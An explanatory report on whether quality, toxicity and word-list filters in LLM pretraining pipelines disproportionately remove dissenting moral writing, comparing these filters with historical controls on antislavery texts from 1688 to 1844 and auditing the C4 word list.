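# Whether quality and toxicity filters remove the dissenting writing in which moral change begins

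## The argument, its counterargument and how web text is filtered

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Developers discard most of this archive before training, using filters, which are automatic rules or models that determine whether a document enters the training collection. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the numbers for a recent case. The developers began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. A series of rules reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. About 3.15 billion of those went into the final training mix, or roughly one in eighty of the original documents.

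Critics of filtering mostly worry about text by and about marginalised groups. This report examines a narrower worry about dissenting moral text, which is writing that argues, against the prevailing view of its time and place, that an accepted practice is wrong or that a condemned one is permissible. Abolitionist writing is the standard example. The definition doesn't depend on whether the writer turns out to be right, so it covers both cranks and reformers, whom contemporaries have often had trouble telling apart.

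### Three premises

The argument that filters damage a model's moral range needs three premises, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

- *The historical premise:* moral reforms first appeared in marginal writing, or in writing that most contemporaries found extreme.
- *The filtering premise:* filters drop such writing at a higher rate than other text of similar worth.
- *The training premise:* a model trained without such writing is worse placed to follow moral change, or to support it.

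The argument depends heavily on the words "of similar worth". A filter that drops most amateur essays will drop most amateur essays about injustice, but that alone doesn't show a bias against dissent. The premise about training also has a weakness, because a model can learn about a reform from histories written after it succeeded. It would take experiments to find out whether those histories work as well as the original debate.

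Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make the closest published statement of the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. They argue that people who hold the dominant view are the most likely to remain at every step, from getting online to being found by the crawler to passing the filter. Their first example of a filter is the classifier OpenAI trained for GPT-3 to pick out the pages most like a set made up of Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages linked from Reddit. It reportedly did well at removing unintelligible text, but what else it removed was "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". The second example comes from the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, whose developers discarded any page containing one of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues expected this to reduce the amount of text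 from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. "If we filter out the discourse of marginalized populations", they write, the training data will lack text that reclaims slurs or describes such people in a positive light.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that social movements produce new norms and language, while a model trained once stays the same. It calls the danger "value-lock", in which technology built on the model "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". For example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and also wrote up earlier ones.

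The two passages together contain most of the argument, but Bender and colleagues don't quite combine them. They attribute value-lock to the cost of retraining and to press coverage that misses or distorts movements, not to filters. Their passage on filters is also about groups of people, while the argument here is about moral positions. The two overlap a good deal but not completely. A comfortable clergyman may write the first tract against some practice, and a page by a member of a persecuted group may contain only recipes. Bender and colleagues also think white supremacist and misogynistic views are already overrepresented in web text, so they are unlikely to want a filter that keeps whatever offends the majority.

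The Wikipedia example also partly weakens the training premise. Once editors had rewritten the encyclopedia, the movement's perspective was part of the text that many filters treat as a model of good writing. Such a filter might exclude a reform's early tracts but admit writing that reflects the reform later, once it has become respectable. The movement's views would then be missing only while it was still disreputable. Those are the years that matter to the argument, but delaying the inclusion of these views does less harm than excluding them permanently.

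Later restatements have mostly kept to the claim about groups. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists, among the side effects of simple filters, the disproportionate removal of text from and about marginalised people and a loss of diversity. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of filters for paired images and text, repeats Muller and Strohmayer's point that cleaning data can erase people in a way that is hard to detect. An essay in Startwords, a Princeton digital humanities journal, comes closer to addressing dissent. It points out that a word list removes text that discusses the listed words as well as text that uses them, including direct criticism of the words. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that quality filters often exclude topics as well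 as communities.

The most recent version of the argument also has the most data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and they describe the result as "epistemic erasure". They also ran three guardrails, which are models that screen a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs. Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged. For 54 sentences, they gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep the text. These findings support the filtering premise less strongly than they appear to. Both annotators were linguistics students, and the researchers had weighted the sample towards sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so 88.5% is not a general error rate. The political sentence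 printed in the paper, a partisan complaint about Democrats and immigration, had passed all four filters, and only the guardrails flagged it.

### The case for filtering

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, defend filtering on the grounds that a significant portion of the raw web is machine-generated spam or pornography, and that models trained on unfiltered web text perform badly. Much of the spam is hardly language, consisting of lists of keywords, boilerplate and strings of special characters. Ziems and colleagues add that developers also want to remove repetition, abuse and personal information, and report that filtering produces safer models that perform better, with less computing. A survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, similarly finds that quality filters usually improve a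 model even though they reduce its training data.

The counterargument claims that filters remove mainly spam, pornography, abuse and broken text, and that models need this material removed. Both claims can be true even if filters also remove some good text, and the people who build filters know this. Penedo and colleagues warn that excessive filtering can bias a model and disproportionately affect minorities, so the only machine-learned filter they used was one that identifies languages. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Gao that aggressive filtering can make a model worse across a wide range of tasks, because the classifier's score is a poor measure of quality.

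Hardly anyone defends training on the raw crawl. Doing so would not help dissenting writers, because a model that has learned to produce keyword spam cannot follow an argument about justice. The dispute is over which filters to use and where to set the threshold, the score at which a document is kept or removed.

### One page through the pipeline

Pipelines for Common Crawl differ in detail but largely share a design, according to *FLUX* (2026), so one invented page can illustrate how they treat many. Suppose a former prisoner keeps a small blog on a free hosting service. One 900-word post argues that solitary confinement is torture and quotes the insults that guards shouted through the door.

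The crawler has to find the post before any filter can run on it. Common Crawl publishes monthly snapshots, each a partial sample of the pages its software can reach from a set of starting addresses that was first crowdsourced in 2008. Bender and colleagues point out that a blog with few links in or out is less likely to be included. If nobody links to the prisoner's post, the crawler may never find it.

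The next filter is the address blocklist, a list of sites whose pages the developer drops without examining their text. Penedo and colleagues used one with 4.6 million domains, together with a score for suspicious words in the address itself. They found that the blocklists in common use contain many false positives, including popular blogging platforms. If the site hosting the prisoner's post is on such a list, the post is dropped whatever it says. The categories can also require judgement. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-first model whose developers used a public blocklist that covers "fake news" as well as pornography, advertising, malware and phishing.

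Software then extracts the text of the post, stripping out the menus, advertisements and footers around it. Poor extraction can cause a page to be discarded later. Penedo and colleagues deleted stray lines such as navigation buttons and "like" counters, and discarded any document if the deletions made up more than 5% of it.

A small classifier then estimates each page's language. The RefinedWeb pipeline kept a page for its English collection only if English was the most likely language and scored at least 0.65. Only 48% of the original documents remained after this step, and language accounted for most of the loss. Much of what an English pipeline discards is therefore text in other languages, such as Portuguese or Japanese, rather than junk or dissent. Ziems and colleagues note that language classifiers are unreliable on minority dialects, so a post in strong dialect is more likely to be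 wrongly discarded than one in standard English.

Simple rules, which developers call heuristics, filter documents by their length, ratio of symbols to words, and number of repeated lines. A document with nine hundred words of ordinary paragraphs should pass, but these rules might remove a protest song with a long refrain.

The insults quoted in the prisoner's post matter at the next stage, where a filter removes any document containing a word on a banned list. Some versions remove only the sentence containing the word, but C4's rule removes the whole post for a single listed insult. Penedo and colleagues avoided such rules because word lists easily block medical and legal pages.

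A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how hateful, abusive, obscene or violent a text appears. For *Dolma* (2024), an earlier open collection from the Allen Institute, the developers trained one on the Jigsaw dataset, a set of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. It works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and the developers removed every sentence that scored above 0.4. The post would probably survive this filter but lose the insults it quoted as evidence, because word pairs give little indication of whether an insult is quoted. Wang and colleagues quote the usual definition of toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition could also cover reformers' writing, because it depends on how readers react, and reformers have often meant to make readers uncomfortable.

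A quality classifier scores a text by how much it resembles examples chosen as good, called the reference corpus, or by how useful another model judged similar texts to be. GPT-3's filter scored resemblance. CCNet, another collection, was filtered by a closely related method. Its developers trained a small language model on Wikipedia, measured how poorly the model predicted each page, and dropped the pages it predicted too poorly. Ziems and colleagues observe that filtering against Wikipedia leaves mostly third-person, neutral and semi-formal text. The prisoner's writing, by contrast, is angry and in the first person. Some developers instead prompt a large model to rate pages against a written definition of quality, which moves the judgement into the wording of the definition. *Dolma* acknowledges that filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

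*Olmo 3* describes a softer way of using such scores. Its developers mainly used chatbot conversations and long answers to questions as examples of good text, which favours patient explanation over polemic. But they first sorted pages into 24 topics, then divided each topic into 20 tiers by score and drew more heavily on the upper tiers. The prisoner's post is therefore ranked only against other pages on its topic, not against physics tutorials. Pages in low tiers appear less often in the training mix, or not at all.

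The last step is to remove duplicates, though the order varies, and the *Olmo 3* developers did this before they scored quality. Software looks for exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages, and keeps one of each. If forty other blogs reprinted the post, the training data includes it once. This doesn't remove any view, but it does remove the evidence that many people thought a text worth copying.

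Outsiders can trace a page like this only where developers publish their methods, and fewer developers now do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight strategies for removing harmful text. Some are the filters just described. The others include training only on authoritative sources, starting from links that Reddit users had upvoted, using human evaluators, and following a vaguely described internal safety policy. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filtering strategy for several models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Tests of the filtering premise therefore rely heavily on open collections, and closed ones could be filtered more or less strictly.

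### Removal rate and share of the discards

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two fractions. The removal rate is the fraction of a given kind of text that a filter drops, while the share of the discards is the fraction of all dropped text that is of that kind. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million pages are dissenting moral texts, and that a filter drops half of all pages and 80% of the dissenting ones. The removal rate for dissenting texts is then 80%, but they make up only 800 of the 5 million discarded pages, or 0.016%.

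| | Dropped | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting moral texts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All other pages | 4,999,200 | 4,999,800 | 9,999,000 |
| All pages | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter removes 80% of dissent, but dissent makes up only 0.016% of what it discards (800 out of 5 million). Most of what the filter removes may well be junk, but that doesn't refute the claim that it removes most dissent.

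Dissent's share of the discarded texts equals its removal rate times its share of the collection, divided by the overall removal rate: 0.8 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00016, or 0.016%. Because dissent is so rare in the collection, its share of the discards stays tiny however much of it the filter removes. If the filter removed all 1,000 dissenting texts, the share would rise only to 0.02%.

Reading a sample of the pages a filter discarded is therefore an unreliable way to check whether it removes dissenting writing. A random sample of 1,000 discarded pages from the example would contain, on average, 0.16 dissenting texts. About 85% of such samples would contain none, so most reviewers would see no sign that the filter removes dissent. Measuring the removal rate requires running the filter on a set of texts already known to be dissenting.

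The 80% removal rate for dissenting texts is informative only when compared with the rate for competent essays on uncontroversial subjects, since the overall rate of 50% includes spam. If the filter removes 20% of those essays, it removes dissent at four times the rate, and the filtering premise holds. If it removes 80% of them too, it is a bad filter for essays in general and removes dissent no more often than the rest. Either way, 200 dissenting texts remain, and whether that is enough concerns the training premise.

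## Antislavery writing and the controls of its own day, 1688 to 1844

Antislavery writing is the usual evidence for the historical premise that reforms begin in marginal or extreme writing. Six antislavery texts from 1688 to 1831 allow a rough check. Each came before people with some power to approve it, suppress it or punish its author, and their responses varied more than the premise suggests.

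### The Germantown petition

In April 1688 four settlers in Germantown, a German- and Dutch-speaking town near Philadelphia, wrote a two-page protest to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. The protest, transcribed on the National Park Service's page *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* (2025), starts from the Golden Rule. No Quaker would want a stranger to sell him for life, so no Quaker should buy another person, whatever that person's "generation, descent or Colour". Europeans at sea dreaded capture by the Turks, and the four men thought it worse for Christians to do the same. They held that buying stolen people was no better than stealing them, and they asked whether slaves did not have "as much right to fight for their freedom" as their owners had to keep them.

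That question amounts to a defence of armed revolt, and the petitioners put it to a body that included slave-owners. Yet the petition is courteous. The petitioners asked the meeting "lovingly" to correct them if Christians really were free to keep slaves. English was not their first language, and they wrote of the "traffik of men-body" and of "negers", then an ordinary Dutch and German word for Black people. A modern filter that scores spelling and vocabulary might mark the text down for these spellings and words, though no Quaker in 1688 is known to have complained about them.

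Quakers governed themselves through local monthly meetings, regional quarterly meetings and a yearly meeting above both. The monthly meeting took up the petition twelve days after its date, found it "so weighty" that it was not expedient "to meddle with it here", and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which sent it on to the Yearly Meeting in June for the same reason. The Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgement because the question had "so general a relation to many other parts", according to the minute quoted in Mueller's *Protest, 1688*. In these minutes, the meetings neither condemned the petition nor answered it. The earliest organised protest against slavery in the colonies therefore had few readers until 1844, when Nathan Kite published it in a Quaker journal.

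The Yearly Meeting had avoided a general argument about justice in 1688, but a milder, more personal text had slightly more effect in 1696. Cadwalader Morgan, a Welsh-born Quaker minister, wrote about whether to buy a slave to free up his own time. He worried that the man might run away or misbehave and bring him "more Loss and Trouble" than profit, and he concluded that he had no freedom to buy anyone. In response, the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves. The advice was not binding, but Mueller counts it as the meeting's first antislavery position.

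### Review before publication

By the eighteenth century Quaker leaders were also controlling what members printed. The Society had no written creed, and approved publications helped to hold its members to common positions. Quakers in Pennsylvania were supposed to submit their manuscripts to the Overseers of the Press, a committee of the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, before publishing them. Like a committee in Britain, the Overseers could approve, revise or reject a text. Publishing without submitting the manuscript was an offence against the Society, as was criticising other Quakers in public. The meeting could disclaim the work in the newspapers and disown the author, which meant expelling him from membership.

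The review system changed what Quakers wrote. The historian Betty Hagglund found that prophetic and mystical texts went out of fashion once it was in place, as did texts by Quakers who criticised other Quakers. Healey (2018) cites her finding in a review of *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, Marcus Rediker's biography. Lay's own book was of both kinds.

Lay was an English-born Quaker a little over four feet tall, a former sailor who lived in a cave for his last twenty-five years. He protested against slavery theatrically, and at one Yearly Meeting he ran a sword through a bladder of red juice and spattered the people near him with mock blood. His book was called *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates* (people who have deserted the faith). On the title page he calls slave-keeping "a notorious sin" and accuses ministers of spreading a "filthy leprosy" by their example. The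 rest mixes scripture, letters, personal reflections and accusations. Lay brought it to the printer Benjamin Franklin as a jumble of loose pages, and Franklin printed it in 1738, though the title page gives 1737.

Lay had not asked the Overseers for approval, and Kaharas writes in *Benjamin Lay* that they would almost certainly have refused him. The Yearly Meeting took out newspaper notices against the book, one of which ran three times in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, which Franklin also owned. Philadelphia Quakers disowned Lay in 1738, saying he had never truly been a member. The book still appeared, because the Overseers had no power over a printer who was not a Quaker. They did control who could speak as a Quaker, and Lay lost that standing. Healey adds that Lay was "easier to sideline once dead" because his theatrics later made most historians of abolition uneasy.

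John Woolman, a Quaker minister from New Jersey, sought approval before publishing. He drafted *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* in 1746, the year he travelled through Virginia, Maryland and North Carolina and saw slavery there. He held it back for eight years, then submitted it to the Overseers in 1754 after his father encouraged him, and they approved it. The title page recommends the essay to Christians "of every denomination" and does not call them apostates. In his journal, Woolman recalled telling an employer that slave-keeping was "inconsistent with the Christian religion", which condemns the practice outright without insulting anyone. The only feature of the essay that a word-list filter might flag is the period racial term in its title.

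According to Kaharas, *Some Considerations* circulated more widely than any earlier Quaker antislavery essay. In the year it was published, the Yearly Meeting issued an epistle against slavery that made much the same argument from the Golden Rule. The Meeting also warned of God's wrath and pointed out that man-stealing was the only theft that the law of Moses punished with death. So the reviewers objected to Lay because he attacked particular Quakers without permission, not because he was severe.

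Politeness alone does not explain Woolman's success, because the Yearly Meeting had heard the Golden Rule argument, courteously put, in 1688 and had done nothing. By 1754 the reviewers had changed. Healey cites Jean Soderlund's research showing that antislavery feeling was already growing among Philadelphia Quakers in the 1730s and 1740s, the years of Lay's loudest protests. In 1758 Woolman spoke at the Yearly Meeting, which then urged members to free their slaves and appointed a committee that included Woolman to visit slaveholding families. Twenty years later the Yearly Meeting had no slaveholders left, according to Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758*.

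Historians differ over how much of this to credit to Lay. Rediker calls him the first revolutionary abolitionist and traces the movement to poor and radical people, well before Enlightenment thinkers and wealthy reformers took it up. Healey finds Rediker's biography persuasive on Lay but asks whether historians have to choose between commoners and elites. Most Quakers who became abolitionists were of middling rank, and enslaved and free Black people were resisting slavery themselves. Other recent historians, including Brycchan Carey and Geoffrey Plank, place Woolman in a tradition of Quaker argument that began well before him. Lay may have forced the Society to confront the question of slavery, and Woolman may have enabled it to reach an answer, but the evidence isn't enough to measure their effects separately.

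### A Cambridge prize and a Boston pamphlet

The British campaign had a more respectable beginning. In 1785 Peter Peckard, the vice-chancellor of Cambridge, set a Latin essay prize on whether it is lawful to make slaves of others against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a young graduate who by his own account entered mainly for the honour of winning, took the prize and then could not stop thinking about the subject. He published an English version in 1786 as *An Essay on the Slavery and Commerce of the Human Species*. It is a scholarly work that covers slavery in the ancient world first and then the African trade. Clarkson drew much of his evidence from Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker and an ally of Woolman. In 1787 he helped found the committee that led the campaign against the British slave trade, which Parliament abolished in 1807.

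Clarkson's essay is the clearest counterexample to the premise. The head of a university chose its topic, the university's examiners awarded it a prize, and a Quaker bookseller published it. Apart from its descriptions of cruelty, such prose contains little that a present-day filter would flag.

David Walker, a free Black man from North Carolina who sold used clothes in Boston, had no such backing. In 1829 he published *Walker's Appeal, in Four Articles*, addressed to the "Coloured Citizens of the World". The preamble is learned in its way. He compares American slavery with that of Egypt, Sparta and Rome, and thinks it would take a Josephus or a Plutarch to list the causes of his people's misery. Later he quotes the Declaration of Independence at white Americans and asks whether they understand their own language.

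Other pages are violent. In the 1830 edition of *Walker's Appeal*, Walker tells white Americans that "your DESTRUCTION is at hand" unless they repent, and he calls slaveholders and their patrols wretches and tyrants. He uses up to six exclamation marks at a time. He tells his Black readers that there is no more harm in killing a man who is trying to kill you than in drinking water when thirsty. A filter that scored the *Appeal* sentence by sentence could pass one sentence and reject another on the same page. The result could also depend on the copy. One version now online is a teaching edition whose editor modernised the spelling and corrected the grammar, while another keeps the text as Walker printed it.

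Southern officials reacted quickly. Sixty copies reached a Black preacher in Savannah in December 1829, and he gave them to the police, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Spooked the South*. Walker sent another thirty to a man in Richmond who had died. A different free Black man began distributing them, and the mayor recovered twenty, according to the Library of Virginia, which cites the state's own papers. Georgia made it a capital crime to circulate such literature. Virginia's legislators also targeted potential readers by banning meetings to teach free Black people and imposing fines on any white person who taught slaves to read or write. North Carolina made it illegal to teach a slave to read.

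Slaveholders offered $10,000 for Walker alive or $1,000 for him dead, according to the City of Boston's *David Walker*. Boston did nothing to stop him. Its mayor, Harrison Gray Otis, thought the pamphlet "extremely bad" but could find no Massachusetts law against it. He advised Southerners to stay calm because of "the insignificance of the writer".

William Lloyd Garrison, a white printer who became the best-known abolitionist in the country, also objected to the radicalism and tone of Walker's *Appeal*, according to NCpedia, and rejected its defence of violence. Yet World History Encyclopedia's *David Walker's Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World* suggests that the pamphlet may have helped move him to start his newspaper, the *Liberator*, in Boston in 1831. He discussed the pamphlet in the first issue, where he also promised to be "as harsh as truth". He demanded immediate emancipation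 and often used insults, regularly calling slaveholders man-stealers, but he did not call for revolt. The paper came out every week until 1865.

Some historians date the abolitionist movement from the *Appeal*, but its direct effects in the South were less clearly progress. Georgia partly banned the import of slaves, and a few politicians spoke of reducing slavery. After Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831, this willingness to limit slavery gave way to open defences of it. According to the Library of Virginia, there is no known evidence that Turner had heard of the pamphlet.

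### The mail after July 1835

The federal mail was a bigger problem for slaveholding states than smuggled pamphlets. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society in New York began mailing newspapers and tracts to prominent Southerners. In a 2001 article excerpted in the Zinn Education Project's *July 29, 1835*, the historian Susan Wyly-Jones reconstructed what happened in Charleston, South Carolina.

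A steamship brought the tracts on the morning of 29 July, and angry recipients soon began returning them. The postmaster, Alfred Huger, refused to surrender the rest to a committee of the city's leading men, because he was a federal officer and the mail was in his care. He agreed to hold the tracts until he had instructions from Washington, and he put them in a separate sack to protect the ordinary mail. That evening the City Guard dispersed a crowd of two or three hundred outside the post office. Later a smaller group, who called themselves the Lynch Men, prised open a window. Because Huger had separated the tracts, they could tell which sack to take, and they left the bags of letters behind. They burned the tracts the next night before nearly 2,000 people.

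Postal officials then began stopping abolitionist papers systematically. The postmaster of New York promised to send none south until he heard from Washington. Huger had guards escort the incoming mail from the dock to his office, where he removed and kept any antislavery papers. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, declined to rebuke him. Kendall had no law to rely on, so he argued that postal officers owed a higher duty to their communities than to the laws, and that when the laws endangered a community "it is patriotism to disregard them". In South Carolina, a Black person caught with the newspapers faced a $1,000 fine for a first offence, fifty lashes for a second and death for a third, according to the historian W. Sherman Savage, cited in BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political*.

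Kendall justified the policy by the effect the papers might have on their readers. In a report reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *The Post-Office Controversy*, he accused the society of printing exaggerated and sometimes false accounts, with pictures meant to stir the passions of Black readers and cause "assassination, and servile war". But the society had addressed the mailing to prominent citizens. Kendall judged the papers by how readers were likely to react, the same standard used in the usual definition of toxicity.

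President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban "incendiary publications" from the Southern mail. A Senate committee under John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, one of slavery's leading defenders, rejected the idea as a violation of freedom of the press. It proposed letting each state decide what was incendiary and forbidding federal postmasters to send a state anything it had banned. Hiland Hall, a representative from Vermont, opposed both plans. He pointed out that the committee's plan would let one state exclude Catholic doctrine and another Protestant doctrine. He also objected that a single postmaster would judge publications in secret, without a trial or jury.

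Congress settled very little with the Post Office Act of 1836, which made it an offence for postmasters to refuse mail "unlawfully" but left the word undefined. Gillman and colleagues explain that several postmasters general took the act to mean that their staff should not deliver antislavery papers where state law prohibited them. The practice lasted for decades and spread to much milder material. In January 1860 a Chicago newspaper reported that a postmaster in Delaware had refused to distribute a paper of "moderate free State sentiments", according to House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College.

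The House of Representatives applied a blunter rule to petitions. Abolitionists sent Congress about 130,000 of them in a single year, and in May 1836 the House voted 117 to 68 to set aside every petition touching slavery. The 1837 version, reproduced in the National Archives' *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*, required such papers to lie on the table "without being debated, printed, read or referred". The rule applied automatically, and its wording covered petitions on either side of the question. Northern Democrats made a practical argument for it, complaining that the petitions took up too much of the House's time, according to Gruberg (2009), in *Gag Rule in Congress*.

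In 1840 the House tightened the rule and refused to accept the petitions at all. John Quincy Adams, the former president, fought the rule for eight years, although he was never an abolitionist. He argued that it violated the right to petition, whatever one thought of slavery. The House repealed it in 1844 by 108 votes to 80, after support among Northern Democrats had weakened.

### How far the premise holds

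Antislavery was a marginal position in the colonies of 1688, and some of its early defenders there were marginal people: four recent immigrants, a disowned Quaker who lived in a cave, and later a Black clothes dealer whom a mayor dismissed as insignificant. To that extent, the premise that moral change begins in dissenting writing is right, but it is much weaker as a claim about harsh writing. Woolman and Clarkson wrote civilly, passed a formal judgement, and have as good a claim as anyone to have started what ended in abolition. A model trained only on polite, well-edited prose from 1786 or earlier could still have had a complete case against slavery in its training data.

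Tone was also a poor guide to what the authorities suppressed. Three meetings passed a courteous petition upward until it disappeared, while Garrison insulted slaveholders in print for thirty-five years under the protection of Massachusetts law. Postmasters and congressmen cared about the subject and its likely effect, so a moderate newspaper could get into trouble with them as easily as a violent one. Automatic filters respond mostly to wording and to resemblance to other texts. If they remove dissent, it will probably be a different part of it from what the authorities suppressed. They would probably remove Walker and Lay before Clarkson, and Walker before Calhoun, whose committee used calm constitutional prose to defend the right of slaveholding states to ban antislavery papers. The gag rule was the old control most like a filter, since it set petitions aside by topic without anyone reading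 them.

Six famous texts are a small and skewed sample. They are famous partly because the cause won, which is also why the petition and the *Appeal* are on government and university websites, where a crawler can easily find them. Today's equivalents don't have that advantage. The record also can't include what people decided not to write. Woolman's gentleness was probably sincere, but he wrote under a system that punished less gentle writing, and Hagglund's finding about Quaker printing suggests that other writers adapted or gave up.

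### The hindsight objection

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that abolition is a misleading example, because people picked it knowing that it had won. Walker complained in the *Appeal* that American preachers formed societies against Freemasonry and drink, and wrote against Sabbath-breaking and Sunday mail, while hardly noticing slavery. Those causes also had confident pamphleteers, but the campaign against the Freemasons collapsed within a few years, and the temperance movement eventually won national Prohibition and then lost it. Most fringe writing of the period led to no reform, so keeping all such writing for the sake of the next Walker would mean keeping many failed arguments too.

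Some of the dissenting writing was also vicious. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, argued in the 1850s that slavery was good for labouring people, including white workers, which was an extreme position even in the South. Readers in Boston or London condemned slavery, so to them his books count as dissenting moral text under the same definition as Walker's, and a rule that protects writing because it dissents would protect both.

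But nobody at the time could have sorted these writings reliably. Otis thought Walker would soon be forgotten. Jackson was sure that "no respectable portion of our countrymen" could feel anything but indignation at the abolitionists' mailings. Garrison agreed with Walker about slavery but thought he went too far. Calhoun and Hall, who agreed about almost nothing else, both denied that Congress should have the power to decide which publications were incendiary. Calhoun objected because a Congress with this power could also declare abolitionist papers harmless and force the South to admit them.

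This reply is good but incomplete. Many of the people who sorted badly had something to lose. Some Quakers in the meetings owned slaves, and Huger had to live in Charleston. Their errors may reflect self-interest more than a general inability to recognise a sound moral argument, and many contemporaries did recognise it, beginning with the slaves themselves. But a developer who wanted to keep the reformers and exclude the cranks would have to decide whose judgement to train the filter on. In 1835 the obvious candidates were a president, a postmaster general and the crowd outside Huger's post office, whom he described as the "most respectable men of all parties".

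## The C4 word list

The Google engineers who built C4 borrowed an existing word list to filter pages, which spared them from deciding whose judgement to use. C4 consists of English web pages from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and Google used it to train its language model T5. The engineers discarded a whole page if a listed word appeared anywhere in its text.

### A list made for photo searches

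The stock photography company Shutterstock wrote the list to keep its search box from making embarrassing suggestions. The notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) give the test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admitted that the answers were subjective and invited readers to add words.

The test makes sense for a search box. If Shutterstock doesn't autocomplete the word "sodomy", a customer can still type it, and no photograph is removed. In C4 the same entry removes an entire document, which could be a court judgment or a history of the law.

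Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023) draws on an interview with one of C4's creators to explain why the team used a public word list. Nine engineers were developing T5, and none of them was "the dataset person". They were reluctant to impose their own beliefs about good web content, and Google would not have let them release a list of their own. The creator considered a public list, which left the judgement to the people who wrote it, "the best bad option" and described the filtering as "bone-headed". The loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

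Few published pipelines still apply the list this way. In their survey of technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier name only T5, Falcon and Gemma under rule-based filtering. Falcon's developers avoided word lists, and Gemma's report mentions only unspecified "heuristics". According to *LDNOOBW V2*, a much longer successor list, nobody maintains the original any more, but Ecosyste.ms' *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, an index entry for the original, records a change in July 2024. *LDNOOBW V2* also reports that the open collection RedPajama uses such lists as one quality criterion. Developers who don't publish their methods could still be using the original list. Orr reports that C4 itself made up 12.5% of the training text for LaMDA, a Google model released after T5.

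### How the code matches words

Hugging Face's *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.9.0)*, a record of changes on a site that hosts datasets, preserves version 2.3.0 of the C4 code. The code first discards any page longer than 190,000 characters. It then goes through the remaining pages line by line, deleting lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. If a line it keeps contains a listed word with a non-letter on either side, the code discards the whole page.

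The rule is slightly looser than "one word anywhere". A listed word in a menu or a headline usually doesn't get the page removed, because the code has already deleted that line. The filter matches only whole words, so "title" passes even though "tit" is on the list. A plural passes unless it is listed separately. The pattern also requires a character before the word, which looks like an oversight, so a listed word passes if it starts a paragraph.

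The code matches words regardless of their meaning. Orr gives examples of birds, plants and other creatures whose names would remove a page from C4, and people's names can do the same. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the list over a 2024 crawl, "dick" was among the five most common matches, along with "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". They had looked only at text that mentioned a known person, so many of the "dick" matches were probably men called Dick. The filter would remove a page about Dick Gregory, the comedian and civil rights campaigner, because of his first name.

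### The audit of the dropped pages

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced versions of C4 with and without the word list, so researchers could see exactly what the list removed. Their token totals count words and punctuation marks.

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
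| After every rule except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| Finished C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

C4's other rules removed most of the discarded text. They filtered out much of the boilerplate, placeholder text and stray computer code before the word list was applied, so the 30 million pages the list removed were mostly readable English.

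To find out what those pages were about, Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 of them at random and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or legal and political subjects. Although most words on the list are sexual, this result casts doubt on the claim that filters mainly remove pornography and abuse. But the remaining 69% was not necessarily worth keeping, because a largely medical cluster can contain some pornography, and the audit didn't measure how much of the rest was abuse or spam.

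Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the pages the model labelled African American English, 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English.

Someone reading the discarded pages would hardly notice those high removal rates. African American English makes up 0.07% of finished C4, or roughly 256,000 pages. A removal rate of 42% therefore implies about 185,000 lost pages, only 0.6% of the 30 million discarded. Someone who read a hundred discarded pages would more likely than not find none in African American English.

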